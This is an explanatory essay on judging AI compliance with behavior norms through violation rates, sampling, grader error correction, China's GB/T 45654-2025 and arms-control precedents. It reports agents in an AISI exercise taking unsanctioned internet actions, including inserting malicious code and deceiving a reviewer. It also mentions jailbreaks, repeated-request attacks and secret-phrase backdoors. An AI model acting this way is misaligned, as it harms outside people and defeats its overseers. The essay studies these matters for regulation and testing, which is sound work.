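# Deciding whether an AI model has broken an agreed behavior norm

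## Why one bad answer does not prove a breach

A behavior norm for AI is a rule about what an AI model may output or do, such as "A chatbot must not explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen." States can write such a norm into a treaty, and a regulator can impose one on the companies in its territory. Someone then has to decide whether a party has complied, which is difficult with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Because of how these models produce text, the same model can answer the same request acceptably a thousand times and then produce a forbidden reply. People can also word their requests to draw out replies that the model ordinarily does not give. An inspector who has one forbidden reply therefore cannot tell from it alone how the model ordinarily behaves.

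### How a model produces a reply

A language model builds a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns these scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text. A 300-token reply therefore takes 300 draws, and an early draw changes the odds in all the later ones. For example, a refusal nearly always follows "Sorry" but usually doesn't follow "Sure".

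Whoever runs the model can make the draws more or less random by setting a number, the temperature $T$. The software divides every score $z_i$ by $T$ before it computes the probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The effect is to raise the odds between any two tokens to the power $1/T$. Suppose that only two openings are in play for some request, and that at temperature 1 the refusing one is 99 times as probable as the complying one. The complying opening then appears 1% of the time. At temperature 0.5 the odds become 99², or 9,801 to 1, and it appears about once in 10,000 replies. At temperature 2 the odds shrink to about 10 to 1, and it appears 9% of the time. At temperature 0, by convention, the software always takes the top-scoring token. At any setting above 0 the formula leaves every token with some probability, however small. (Many services also cut off the least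 probable tokens before the draw. That makes some replies truly impossible, but it does nothing where the forbidden continuation is a fairly plausible one.)

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't fully solve the problem in practice, because the same prompt can still produce different replies. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test in which a large open model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens; then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The replies differed because a computer rounds as it adds, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of a token's score. That order depends on how many other requests the server is handling. When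 two tokens are nearly tied, the last digits determine which one the model picks.

When the team rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the load, all 1,000 replies came out identical. The new code was slower, and a job on a smaller model that had taken 26 seconds now took 42 to 55. A provider can therefore make a model repeat itself exactly, but this wouldn't help an inspector much, because users don't all word a request the same way. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites work in which small changes in phrasing or format moved leading models between refusing and complying at rates of 5 to 20 percent. Even without randomness in the calculations, differences in wording would still produce forbidden replies at some rate.

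In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds. An AI grader classified each reply as a refusal, partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the requests got a mix of categories across their 20 replies. One request for harmful instructions produced 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests with mixed results rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1.

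Some of that variation is noise from the grading, since two AI graders agreed on only 89.1% of the replies that both of them labeled. The models are also far smaller than those behind the big commercial services, so the percentages probably don't carry over. Two findings matter more for a regulator than the exact percentages. First, the rate of full compliance with the requests was lowest, at 3.0%, when the temperature was 1, perhaps because the replies had become less coherent, so a higher temperature did not always mean more violations. Second, stability depended heavily on the subject. Of the requests about copyrighted material, 89.3% gave unstable results, while none of the 15 about self-harm did. A model therefore has no single propensity to misbehave that one test could reveal. Even for a fixed request, a single test of Llama 3.1 8B matched the result of repeated testing only 92.5%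 of the time.

### Violation and breach

A *violation* is one output or action that the norm forbids, while a *breach* is a finding that a party to the norm failed to meet its obligation. A reader can establish a violation by comparing a text with the rule, but establishing a breach requires judging a company or a state. The text alone is rarely enough for that judgment, because several people helped produce it.

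The EU's AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, defines the terms *provider* and *deployer*, and Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, publishes a table of the definitions. A *provider* develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority, except where the use is personal and non-professional. That exception excludes private individuals who use AI for themselves. Here, *user* covers them and anyone else who types the requests. An AI company might provide a model, an insurer might deploy it in its customer chat, and a policyholder might type questions into it. A company that runs its own chatbot is both provider and deployer.

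The provider may have trained the model carelessly, or the insurer may have raised the temperature or switched off a filter. The policyholder may have used a *jailbreak*, an input built to make a model do what its provider or deployer trained or configured it to refuse, for instance by presenting the forbidden request as part of a story. Larsen points out that an attacker could also exploit the sampling itself. The simplest way is to send the same request repeatedly. If a request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a forbidden reply, someone who sends it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one ($1 - 0.999^{1000}$). A screenshot of that reply would not show how many times the request was sent.

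### The example: 100 million requests a day

Suppose that a group of states agrees on a norm against a certain kind of reply. They accept at most 1 violation in 1,000 ordinary requests. The share of requests that end in a violation is the *violation rate*, and the highest rate that the norm accepts is the *threshold*. One service in one of these states answers 100 million requests a day. (The numbers are there for easy arithmetic. For the most dangerous kinds of reply, states would surely want a much lower threshold.)

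A service that sits exactly at the threshold produces 100,000 violations a day, and its provider is in compliance. That will strike many people as scandalous, and the obvious response is to forbid the reply altogether and treat any violation as a breach. But consider a service that is a thousand times better than the norm requires, with a rate of 1 in a million. It still produces 100 violations a day, roughly one every 14 minutes. If each request carries the same small chance $p$ independently of the others, the probability of a day with no violation at all is $(1-p)^{100{,}000{,}000}$, which gives:

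| Violation rate | Expected violations per day | Chance of a day with none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | effectively zero |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 | effectively zero |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.001 | 99.9% |

The service would need a violation rate of about 1 in 700 billion to have a 95% chance of going a year without a violation. Unless rates fall that far, every large service would break a rule that allows no violations, and most would break it every day. Such a rule would not separate careful providers from careless ones, and the authorities would punish whichever providers they happened to examine.

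Under a rule that allows no violations, a service's result also depends more on its size than on its safety. Suppose a small service handles 5,000 requests a day and violates the norm in 1 of every 500, while a large service handles 100 million and violates it in 1 of every 1,000,000. The small service has 10 violations a day and the large one has 100, so the small service looks ten times better on a raw count. But its violation rate is 2,000 times the large service's, and it is the only one of the two that exceeds the agreed threshold of 1 in 1,000.

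Engineers in older fields have met this difficulty. Levy and Perl describe how aviation standards limit the probability of failure in a safety-critical function such as flight control to one in a billion per working hour, which is extremely strict but still above zero. A legislature can ban an output outright, as the EU has done for AI-generated sexual imagery of people who did not consent and for child sexual abuse material. That ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Even with a ban, someone has to work out which party is responsible for a given image.

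### What a single violation proves

If an investigator confirms that the forbidden reply is genuine, it proves that the system can violate the norm in at least one set of circumstances. If the provider had claimed that this was impossible, the claim is false.

One bad answer gives almost no information about how often a service violates a norm. At 100 million answers a day, a service with a violation rate of 1 in a million produces 100 violations daily, and one with a rate of 1 in 100 produces a million. A journalist could have a screenshot of a violation from either service within hours, even though the first complies with the example norm by a wide margin and the second has ten times the permitted rate.

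A reader also cannot tell from the reply alone whether it followed an ordinary question or an afternoon of jailbreak attempts. The example norm limits violations in ordinary requests, so a reply to a jailbreak may not count toward that limit, though it may well bear on a separate requirement that the model resist manipulation. Nor can the reader tell who is at fault, since the same words could come from a badly trained model or from a sound one that a deployer has misconfigured.

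### International rules in late 2026

The example is hypothetical because, as of early December 2026, no international agreement in force appears to bind states on how AI models behave. The closest treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and still lacks the ratifications it needs to take effect. The two leading AI powers have come closest with an understanding on human involvement in military decisions, which Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached in November.

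The Convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, as Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains. In October the Dutch government's treaty database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories and a single ratification, the EU's. (Levy and Perl date its entry into force to November 2025, which does not fit that record.)

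The Trump–Xi understanding is closer to a behavior norm. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, they have yet to settle which operations count as major. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ could not report their content or a timetable (*Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

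Domestic law has a similar gap. Levy and Perl argue that the main regulatory frameworks require safety without setting an acceptable probability of failure. This is broadly right, although a Chinese standard does set numbers.

### What a verdict requires

In the earlier example of the service with 100 million requests a day, another state might accuse the provider, and the government behind it, of breaking the norm. Whoever rules on the accusation needs to answer the following questions in order, because each answer depends on the ones before it.

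1. What exactly counts as a violation, and over which mix of requests does the limit of 1 in 1,000 apply?
2. Which replies should the inspectors collect, and who decides whether each one is a violation?
3. If the rate in the sample is above or below 1 in 1,000, is the gap too large to be luck?
4. How much effort does it take to force a forbidden reply out of the model on purpose, and how much resistance did the norm require?
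5. Did the violations come from something that the provider did or neglected, or from the deployer or the user? Where the case rests on one reported reply, can investigators trace it or reproduce it?
6. If the provider failed, did the state also fail in something that it had itself promised to do?

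## Stating the norm as a permitted violation rate

The example norm accepts at most 1 violation in 1,000 ordinary requests. Two inspectors could apply it to the same service and reach opposite verdicts, because it doesn't specify whether a long conversation counts once or once per reply, which requests are "ordinary", how many days of traffic to average, or whether a mild violation counts as much as a serious one. The drafters need to settle these questions before anyone collects data, because afterwards each side will know which reading favors it and will argue for that reading.

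### What to count

Suppose that each reply has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a violation. Then about 2% of 20-reply conversations contain at least one violation ($1-0.999^{20}$), and 39% of users who receive 500 replies get at least one. It would be accurate for the provider to report a violation rate of 0.1% and for a newspaper to report that about two in five regular users have received a violation.

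Real violations probably cluster within conversations, since each reply depends on what came before it. Suppose two services each hold 5,000 conversations of 20 replies, and each produces 100 violations, a rate of 0.1% per reply. On the first service, the violations fall in 100 different conversations, so 2% of conversations contain a violation. On the second, they fill five conversations, so only 0.1% do. If the norm allowed violations in at most 1% of conversations, only the first service would break it.

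Counting replies also lets a provider lower its violation rate by making the model split long answers or ask more questions, because every harmless extra reply enlarges the total. It can also miss violations, since a user may collect forbidden instructions in ten pieces, none of which would be a violation alone. Counting conversations solves both problems, except when a user opens a new conversation for each piece. Counting by user would catch that too, but the provider would have to link everything each person has ever asked, which would greatly reduce users' privacy.

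For an agent, a model that works through a task on its own by running programs or visiting websites, the natural unit is the task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran into the counting problem in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organizations. They included attempts to get malicious code into public software and to deceive the person reviewing it. The institute found no resulting harm. Most of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the rest from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

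| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Actions | Share of runs | Actions per 100 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 | 21% | 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 | 3% | 6 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 | 8% | 16 |

If a typical run took 500 steps (an invented figure), the rate per step would be about 0.03%. AISI reports that the 19 actions were not separate incidents and came mainly from one agent's sustained effort, so a count of incidents would be lower than the count of actions. The runs weren't fully separate either, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. A norm that counts runs should therefore also require inspectors to isolate runs from one another, so that one bad run can't affect the next.

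### Which requests count

A rate is a share of something, so the norm needs an agreed mix of requests over which to calculate it. This is its *reference use*. Levy and Perl want a public authority to fix both the acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs before any test begins, since engineers can't derive either from the system itself. The total risk is then a sum over the different conditions of use, with a weight for how often each occurs. For a language model, with kinds of request $i$, their shares of use $w_i$ and their violation rates $p_i$, the overall violation rate is

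$$p = \sum_i w_i\, p_i$$

Suppose a model violates the norm in 5% of requests about chemistry and in 0.01% of all others. If chemistry makes up 1% of requests, the overall rate is 0.06%, and the service complies with a limit of 0.1%. If chemistry makes up 3%, the rate is 0.16%, and the service exceeds the limit even though the model hasn't changed.

Drafters could take the mix of requests from each service's real traffic. The rate would then reflect what the public receives, but a provider could fall out of compliance because a school assignment led to more chemistry questions, and a service could improve its score by attracting small talk. A fixed mix, the same for every service, avoids both problems, but it will stop matching real use unless someone revises it. For a norm between states, a fixed mix seems better to me than live traffic only if the parties trust whoever revises it.

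 Levy and Perl themselves warn that a badly chosen range of inputs produces a certificate for the wrong thing.

The mix also affects how to interpret the AISI figures. The institute had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a configuration error made the task look impossible to solve by permitted means, although agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. The 21% for Mythos 5 is the rate in that exercise, and AISI does not claim to know how likely such behavior is elsewhere.

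### Period and severity

Suppose a service has a violation rate of 0.05% all year, except for one week after a faulty update, when the rate is 2%. Its yearly average is 0.09%, so it complies with a limit of 0.1%. At 100 million requests a day, there would be 14 million violations in that week alone. Applying the limit to each week would catch the failure, but inspectors would need a fresh sample every week. A reasonable compromise is to average over a quarter and start a new period whenever the provider substantially changes the model. Levy and Perl likewise call for a new certificate after every material update.

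Drafters can account for severity by assigning points to each violation and limiting the total, but a provider can then offset a grave violation by preventing enough mild ones. If an insult counts 1 point and a usable recipe for a poison counts 50, preventing 50 insults makes up for one recipe. Setting separate limits for mild and grave violations avoids this.

### Forms of threshold

The simplest threshold is zero, and the next simplest is a fixed rate such as 1 in 1,000. A third form compares the system with a baseline. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, combines a fixed rate with a baseline. Its top grade, "Excellent", requires that at most 0.1% of responses be violations. The other grades depend on the system's violation rate divided by that of a reference system:

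| Grade | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Excellent | violation rate of at most 0.1% |
| Very Good | at most 0.5 times the reference rate |
| Good | between 0.5 and 1.5 times |
| Fair | from 1.5 to just under 3 times |
| Poor | 3 times or more |

If the test questions turn out to be unusually hard, a comparison helps because both systems do worse and the ratio may change little. States also don't have to argue about the right absolute number. But the result depends on the baseline. If the reference system violates the norm in 10% of its responses, a system that violates it in 14% is still rated "Good". If the baseline is the industry average, all providers can get worse together without any of them failing.

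Whichever form the drafters choose, an average can hide a high violation rate in one subgroup. Suppose that 95% of a service's requests are in English, with a violation rate of 0.05%, and 5% are in another language, with a rate of 1%. The overall rate is just under 0.1%, so the service passes a 0.1% limit even though the rate in the second language is ten times that limit. Drafters can address this by setting a separate limit for each language or subject. *AILuminate* does something similar by grading each hazard category separately as well as overall. Separate limits require more testing, because each subgroup needs a large enough sample of its own.

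### China's numerical standard

China already has a norm of this kind. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers generative AI services offered to the public. It requires at least 90% of sampled model output to be free of 31 listed risks, all of which count equally. The risks include incitement to subvert state power, discrimination, breaches of business ethics, and medical or financial answers too unreliable to help the user.

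Under Appendix B of the standard, assessors build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least monthly. The bank must hold at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political, social and discrimination risks, and at least 20 on each of the other 14. The assessors draw at least 1,000 questions and have people check the model's answers. They also draw at least 1,000 for checks by technical means such as keywords and classification models. The model has to reach 90% in both.

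Two further tests concern refusals:

| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output free of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 by hand and 1,000 by technical means | at least 90% |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | refuses at most 5% |

The last row matters for any norm that limits violations, because a model that refused everything would have a violation rate of zero and be useless. The standard therefore also limits refusals of legitimate questions on topics such as China's political system, history and customs, as well as gender, age and health.

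The permitted violation rates of 10% in the Chinese standard and 0.1% in the example norm measure different things, so the higher rate is not necessarily laxer. The Chinese test questions target the listed risks, so a 10% violation rate on them doesn't mean that a tenth of ordinary replies are violations. The standard also defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any further processing, so filters in the finished service may stop some of the violations that the test counts.

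A model can achieve a high average score while failing every question on a particular risk. If the assessors used a full bank of 2,000 questions, with 50 on each of four risks, a model could fail all 200 questions on those risks and still score exactly 90%. The refusal test may not catch such failures either. If a bank of 500 questions had 20 on the promotion of terrorism, a model could answer all 20, refuse the other 480 and pass with 96%.

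The standard's legal force is weaker than its wording. Chinese national standards are either mandatory or recommended, according to Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, and a commercial catalogue's entry, *GB/T 45654-2025*, lists this one as recommended. The standard labels its Appendix B "for Reference". Companies still have reason to follow the standard, because binding rules from 2023 require a security assessment for services that can influence public opinion. The standard's introduction presents it as support for registration and testing. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), a legal guide, describes a security standard for generative AI, probably an earlier version of this one, as a key reference for companies that want to register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. CSET, the American research center that published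 the English translation, doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable, given fierce competition and the pace of new models.

### Limiting the true rate or the sample

The 90% rule also raises a question about what exactly it limits. Environmental regulators met the same question with pollution, which varies from day to day and which they can only sample. Barnett and O'Hagan (1997), in *Setting Environmental Standards*, distinguished several kinds of limit:

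- An *ideal standard* limits the true state of affairs, such as the real average level of a pollutant. Nobody can observe this directly, and the standard does not explain how to check it.
- A *realizable standard* limits the result of a specified sample. Anyone can tell whether a party has met it, but the result may misrepresent the true level.
- A *statistically verifiable ideal standard* limits the true level and also states how much assurance a test must give that the limit holds.

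Barnett and O'Hagan considered the first two unsatisfactory on their own and recommended the combined form. Barnett and Bown (2002) report in *Statistically meaningful standards for contaminated sites using composite sampling* that Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution endorsed the recommendation in 1998.

American ozone rules show how much an ideal standard and its realizable version can differ. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing Formulations for U.S. Environmental Regulatory Standards for Ozone* (Thompson, Cox and colleagues, 2000) examined a rule that allowed each monitoring site an expected one day a year with ozone above 0.12 parts per million. This is an ideal standard because "expected" refers to a long-run average. In practice, regulators counted the days above that level over three years and failed any site with four or more.

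Three years is a short time to judge a long-run average. If high-ozone days occurred independently, a site with a true average of exactly one a year would fail about 35% of the time, and a site with a true average of 1.5, which breaks the ideal standard, would pass about 34% of the time. Real high-ozone days cluster in hot spells, so these figures are only illustrative. Thompson and colleagues also judged the error rates of the official tests to be poor.

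The example norm is an ideal standard, whereas the Chinese rule is a realizable one because it defines the 90% as a share of *sampled* content. If assessors sample 1,000 answers, a model with 100 violations passes and one with 101 fails. The rule doesn't specify how confident assessors must be about the true violation rate, so a model whose true rate is near 10% can pass or fail by chance. It is also unclear which true rate the sample should estimate, because two assessors can both meet the requirements of Appendix B with question banks of very different difficulty.

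The drafters could turn the example norm into a statistically verifiable ideal standard by writing: "In each quarter, the true violation rate over the reference use must not exceed 1 in 1,000, and the inspectors' test must have at most a 5% chance of clearing a service that exceeds that rate." Levy and Perl's proposal has the same structure. It fixes a limit publicly, and its test certifies a system only if a calculated upper bound on the system's failure rate is below that limit.

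The second half of the sentence determines who bears the burden of proof. Thompson and colleagues require the site to prove that it complies, reasoning that American clean-air law treats a false finding of compliance as the worse error. Barnett and O'Hagan had earlier required proof that the site does not comply. States that fear false accusations from one another may well prefer Barnett and O'Hagan's version.

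### Does a permitted rate license violations?

Many people will object that a norm with a permitted violation rate gives providers permission to do something forbidden. The same argument has come up in arms control. In the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons above 150 kilotons. Weapon designers could not predict a test's yield exactly, so the two sides also agreed that one or two slight, unintended overshoots a year would not violate the treaty, but that either side could demand consultations about them. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduces this understanding.

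In the 1976 *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, Fred Iklé called this understanding too loose and warned that it could cause serious difficulties in monitoring compliance and draw criticism in the Senate. He proposed to tighten the criteria and get a formal Soviet commitment to them, rather than abolish the tolerance.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 set no permitted violation rate. It allowed underground tests but barred any that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders, and gases and particles kept escaping. The National Security Archive (2013) has published documents in which American officials confront the Soviets about such leaks and the Soviets deny them. Washington also thought the rule covered gases, while Moscow thought it covered only particles.

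In 1971, an American official told a British diplomat that Washington did not raise every Soviet leak, though there had been six in the past year, and referred to a "gentlemen's agreement" not to publicize them. The United States had reason to keep quiet because its own Baneberry test had sent radioactive particles into Canada in December 1970. The official limit was still zero, but Washington and Moscow decided privately which leaks to complain about.

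A zero limit for a large AI service would probably end the same way. An accuser could find a violation by almost any such service, so the choice of whom to accuse would be political. A published rate at least applies to everyone. Levy and Perl compare it to a speed limit, which reflects an accident rate that society tolerates for the sake of mobility. The comparison also partly answers the objection, because a driver who keeps to the limit may still be liable for injuring someone through carelessness. Similarly, a provider under the threshold could still owe a correction or compensation for a particular violation.

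The objection does hold against a provider that uses up its allowance on purpose. Suppose a service has a violation rate of 1 in a million. Its provider could remove an expensive filter, let the rate rise almost a thousandfold and still be below 1 in 1,000. The nuclear understanding guarded against this by excusing only *unintended* overshoots. An AI norm could include the same word, or it could forbid a new version of a model from having a much higher violation rate than the old one.

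### Norms that a rate suits badly

A permitted rate works best when harm builds up gradually over many violations, as with insults or sloppy medical advice. It works badly for help with weapons that could kill thousands of people, because one complete and correct answer to the wrong person may be enough. Even a limit of 1 in a million would allow the example service 100 such answers a day. A tolerable limit would have to be far lower, which would make it hard to verify by sampling.

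Measuring the violation rate over the reference use can also hide a complete lack of protection. Suppose that 1 in 10 million ordinary requests seeks help with such a weapon, and that the model always gives it. The violation rate is then 1 in 10 million, ten thousand times lower than the example norm allows. Drafters could instead count only requests that seek this help. But people who want it badly will rephrase a request and try again, so a minimum on the effort needed to get an answer fits the danger better than a limit on the share of requests answered.

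A permitted violation rate also works poorly for hidden behavior. If someone has trained a model to misbehave only when a secret phrase appears (a backdoor), the violation rate in any ordinary sample would be zero. The Chinese standard requires providers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors and deal with any they find, rather than setting a percentage.

Some norms also cover too few events for a rate to be useful. If a state conducts three major military operations in a year and starts one without a human involved, its violation rate is 33%, but investigators can examine each operation individually.

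## Drawing the sample and grading the answers

Suppose the drafters have settled the unit of count, the reference use and the limit of 1 in 1,000. Nobody can read 100 million replies a day, so inspectors must estimate the violation rate from a sample. They choose requests that represent the reference use, fix the exact system to test, collect one or more replies to each request, and grade each reply. A mistake at any of these steps can shift the result by more than the 0.1% that the norm allows.

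### Where the requests come from

Expert inspectors can write the requests themselves. They know which questions come close to the forbidden subject, and a provider can't tune its model to requests it has never seen. But the inspectors work slowly, don't write the way most users do, and only test for failures that occur to them.

Evaluators can base some test scenarios on past incidents. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes how, after the July exercise in which agents acted against outsiders, AISI built 100 varied simulated scenarios to learn how common such behavior was. That approach covers only known failures. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) quotes AISI's caution that a full assessment also requires spotting failures that earlier models never showed.

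A language model can write thousands of requests with little effort, but the violation rate also depends on how people instruct it and which requests they keep. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 write test prompts for each of a developer's rules, then chose 20 per rule to get a range of compliant and non-compliant responses. This works well for comparing models, but it can't measure the violation rate over a reference use, because a different selection would have given a different rate.

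Requests from real traffic match actual use best. For example, AISI's RealityTest benchmark checks whether AI systems disclose what they are, using questions based on how real users ask in five languages. But real requests can be very private, and the rare kinds hardly appear in a sample. If 1 request in 10,000 touches the forbidden subject, a random sample of 5,000 has a 61% chance of containing none. Inspectors can sample extra requests of the rare kind, or write some if necessary, and then weight each kind by its share of the reference use.

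States that distrust each other will also want proof that nobody swapped the requests after seeing the replies. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, fixed their test questions in advance and computed a hash of the question file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. Inspectors could publish such a hash before a test and the requests afterwards.

### Thirty replies to one request

Sending each request 30 times helps catch a violation that the model produces one time in ten, which a single reply will usually miss. But replies to the same request tend to get the same grade, so a thirtieth refusal after 29 others adds very little. The 3,000 replies from sending 100 requests 30 times each therefore carry much less information than replies to 3,000 different requests would.

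The *intraclass correlation* $r$ measures this resemblance. It is 0 if two replies to the same request are no more alike than replies to different requests, and 1 if all replies to a request get the same grade. With $m$ replies to each request, the variance of the estimated rate is larger than for independent replies by a factor called the *design effect*:

$$D = 1 + (m-1)r$$

Dividing the number of replies by $D$ gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent replies that would give an equally precise estimate. With 30 replies per request and a correlation of 0.5, $D$ is 15.5, so the 3,000 replies are worth about 194. For 100 requests at the same correlation:

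| Replies per request | Total replies | Design effect | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 1.5 | 133 |
| 5 | 500 | 3 | 167 |
| 30 | 3,000 | 15.5 | 194 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 500.5 | 200 |

No number of repeats can lift the effective sample size above 200.

A correlation of 0.5 would arise if 1 request in 500 produced a violation half the time and the other requests never did. The overall violation rate would be 0.1%, exactly at the limit. A sample of 100 requests, with 30 replies to each, has an 82% chance of missing every bad request, in which case the inspectors find no violations in 3,000 replies. If the sample contains one bad request, they find about 15 violations, a rate of 0.5%, which is five times the limit. With 3,000 different requests and one reply to each, the chance of finding no violations is 5%.

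Inspectors should therefore devote most of their testing to new requests. Some repeats are still useful because they show whether a request produces a violation regularly or only occasionally, and inspectors need them to estimate $r$. Repeats also make sense when each new scenario takes a lot of work to build.

Replies can resemble each other for other reasons, for example because one expert wrote a batch of requests or one user sent them. Inspectors can allow for this without a formula by resampling whole groups. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, uses this method, called a cluster bootstrap. A computer drew 82 papers with replacement from the original 82, kept all the data on each drawn paper together, recalculated the result, and repeated this 10,000 times. The spread of the 10,000 results shows how uncertain the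 original result is. For a behavior norm, the computer would draw whole requests, each with all its replies.

### When the grader makes mistakes

People can grade a few thousand replies, but larger samples usually need a language model as grader. Two numbers describe a grader's accuracy. *Sensitivity* is the share of real violations it flags, and *specificity* is the share of acceptable replies it passes.

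A grader with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99% sounds good. Suppose it grades 100,000 replies from a service with a true violation rate of 0.1%:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violations | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Acceptable replies | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All replies | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

The grader flags about 1.1% of the replies, and about 91% of those flags are wrong. An accuser who relied on the raw count would claim that the service's violation rate was eleven times the limit, when the service actually complies.

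A formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 corrects for this. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model graders. Let $\theta$ be the true violation rate, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity. The flagged share $p$ consists of the violations that the grader catches and the acceptable replies that it wrongly flags:

$$p = s\theta + (1-c)(1-\theta)$$

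Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

In the example, this is (0.01094 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.1%, which is correct.

The inspectors don't know $s$ and $c$, so they have to estimate them from a *calibration set*, a smaller set of replies that people have also graded. Suppose they estimate the specificity at 99% when it is really 98.9%. The grader then flags 1.19% of the replies, and the formula gives a violation rate of 0.21%, twice the limit. If the specificity is really 99.1%, the formula gives a rate slightly below zero. To estimate the specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to grade about 38,000 acceptable replies, and the remaining uncertainty would still be as large as the limit.

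Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the calibration set in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They also show how to divide the human grading between violations and acceptable replies. Graders start with a small pilot, such as ten examples of each, and then label more of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty, which is almost always the acceptable replies when violations are rare. In one of the paper's examples, with a fairly weak grader, about 200 human-graded examples narrow the interval to 10 percentage points. That may be narrow enough to compare two chatbots, but it is a hundred times the limit in the example norm.

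When the limit is low, it is better to have people check every flag. In the example, they would read 1,094 replies instead of 100,000 and confirm 95 violations. Dividing by the sensitivity of 95% gives an estimated 100 violations, a rate of 0.1%. If the sensitivity were really 90%, people would confirm 90 violations, and dividing by 95% would give a rate of 0.095%, a harmless error. Inspectors can estimate the sensitivity by planting known violations among the replies. This assumes that people grade correctly, so more than one person should grade the hard cases.

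There are also alternatives to the Rogan–Gladen formula. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) presents a method for graders whose error rates stay within known bounds. PPI++ starts from the violation rate in the human-graded set and adjusts it according to how much more or less often the model grader flags replies in the large sample than in that set. It can be more precise, but Lee and colleagues found that existing alternatives become biased when the two sets contain different mixes of replies. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stays unbiased in that case, which matters because inspectors will deliberately fill a calibration set with violations they would otherwise rarely find.

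A weakness of the Rogan–Gladen formula is that it assumes the grader makes errors at the same rates in both sets. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing a calibration for another model depends on this assumption. It also warns that the correction becomes unstable with a weak grader, because the denominator $s + c - 1$ is then close to zero.

### Tests of written rules

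Two projects have applied these methods to written rules, and in both the results depend heavily on the wording and the grader. *SpecEval* measures whether models follow the rules that developers publish for them, testing 16 models from six developers with 2,360 prompts based on 118 rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For the main result, Ahmed and colleagues used a model from each developer both to answer the prompts and to grade the answers, reasoning that a developer's model should at least satisfy the developer's own rules when it grades itself. Anthropic's model scored 81.6%, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. Averaging three graders from different developers gave similar scores.

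Some of the failures came from the rules themselves. An OpenAI rule on preventing imminent harm called for disclaimers and generic advice. When several models explained how to perform CPR, the graders followed the rule's text and marked them as non-compliant, although CPR could save the person's life. A better grader wouldn't have solved this, so drafters should test a norm's wording on sample replies before adopting it.

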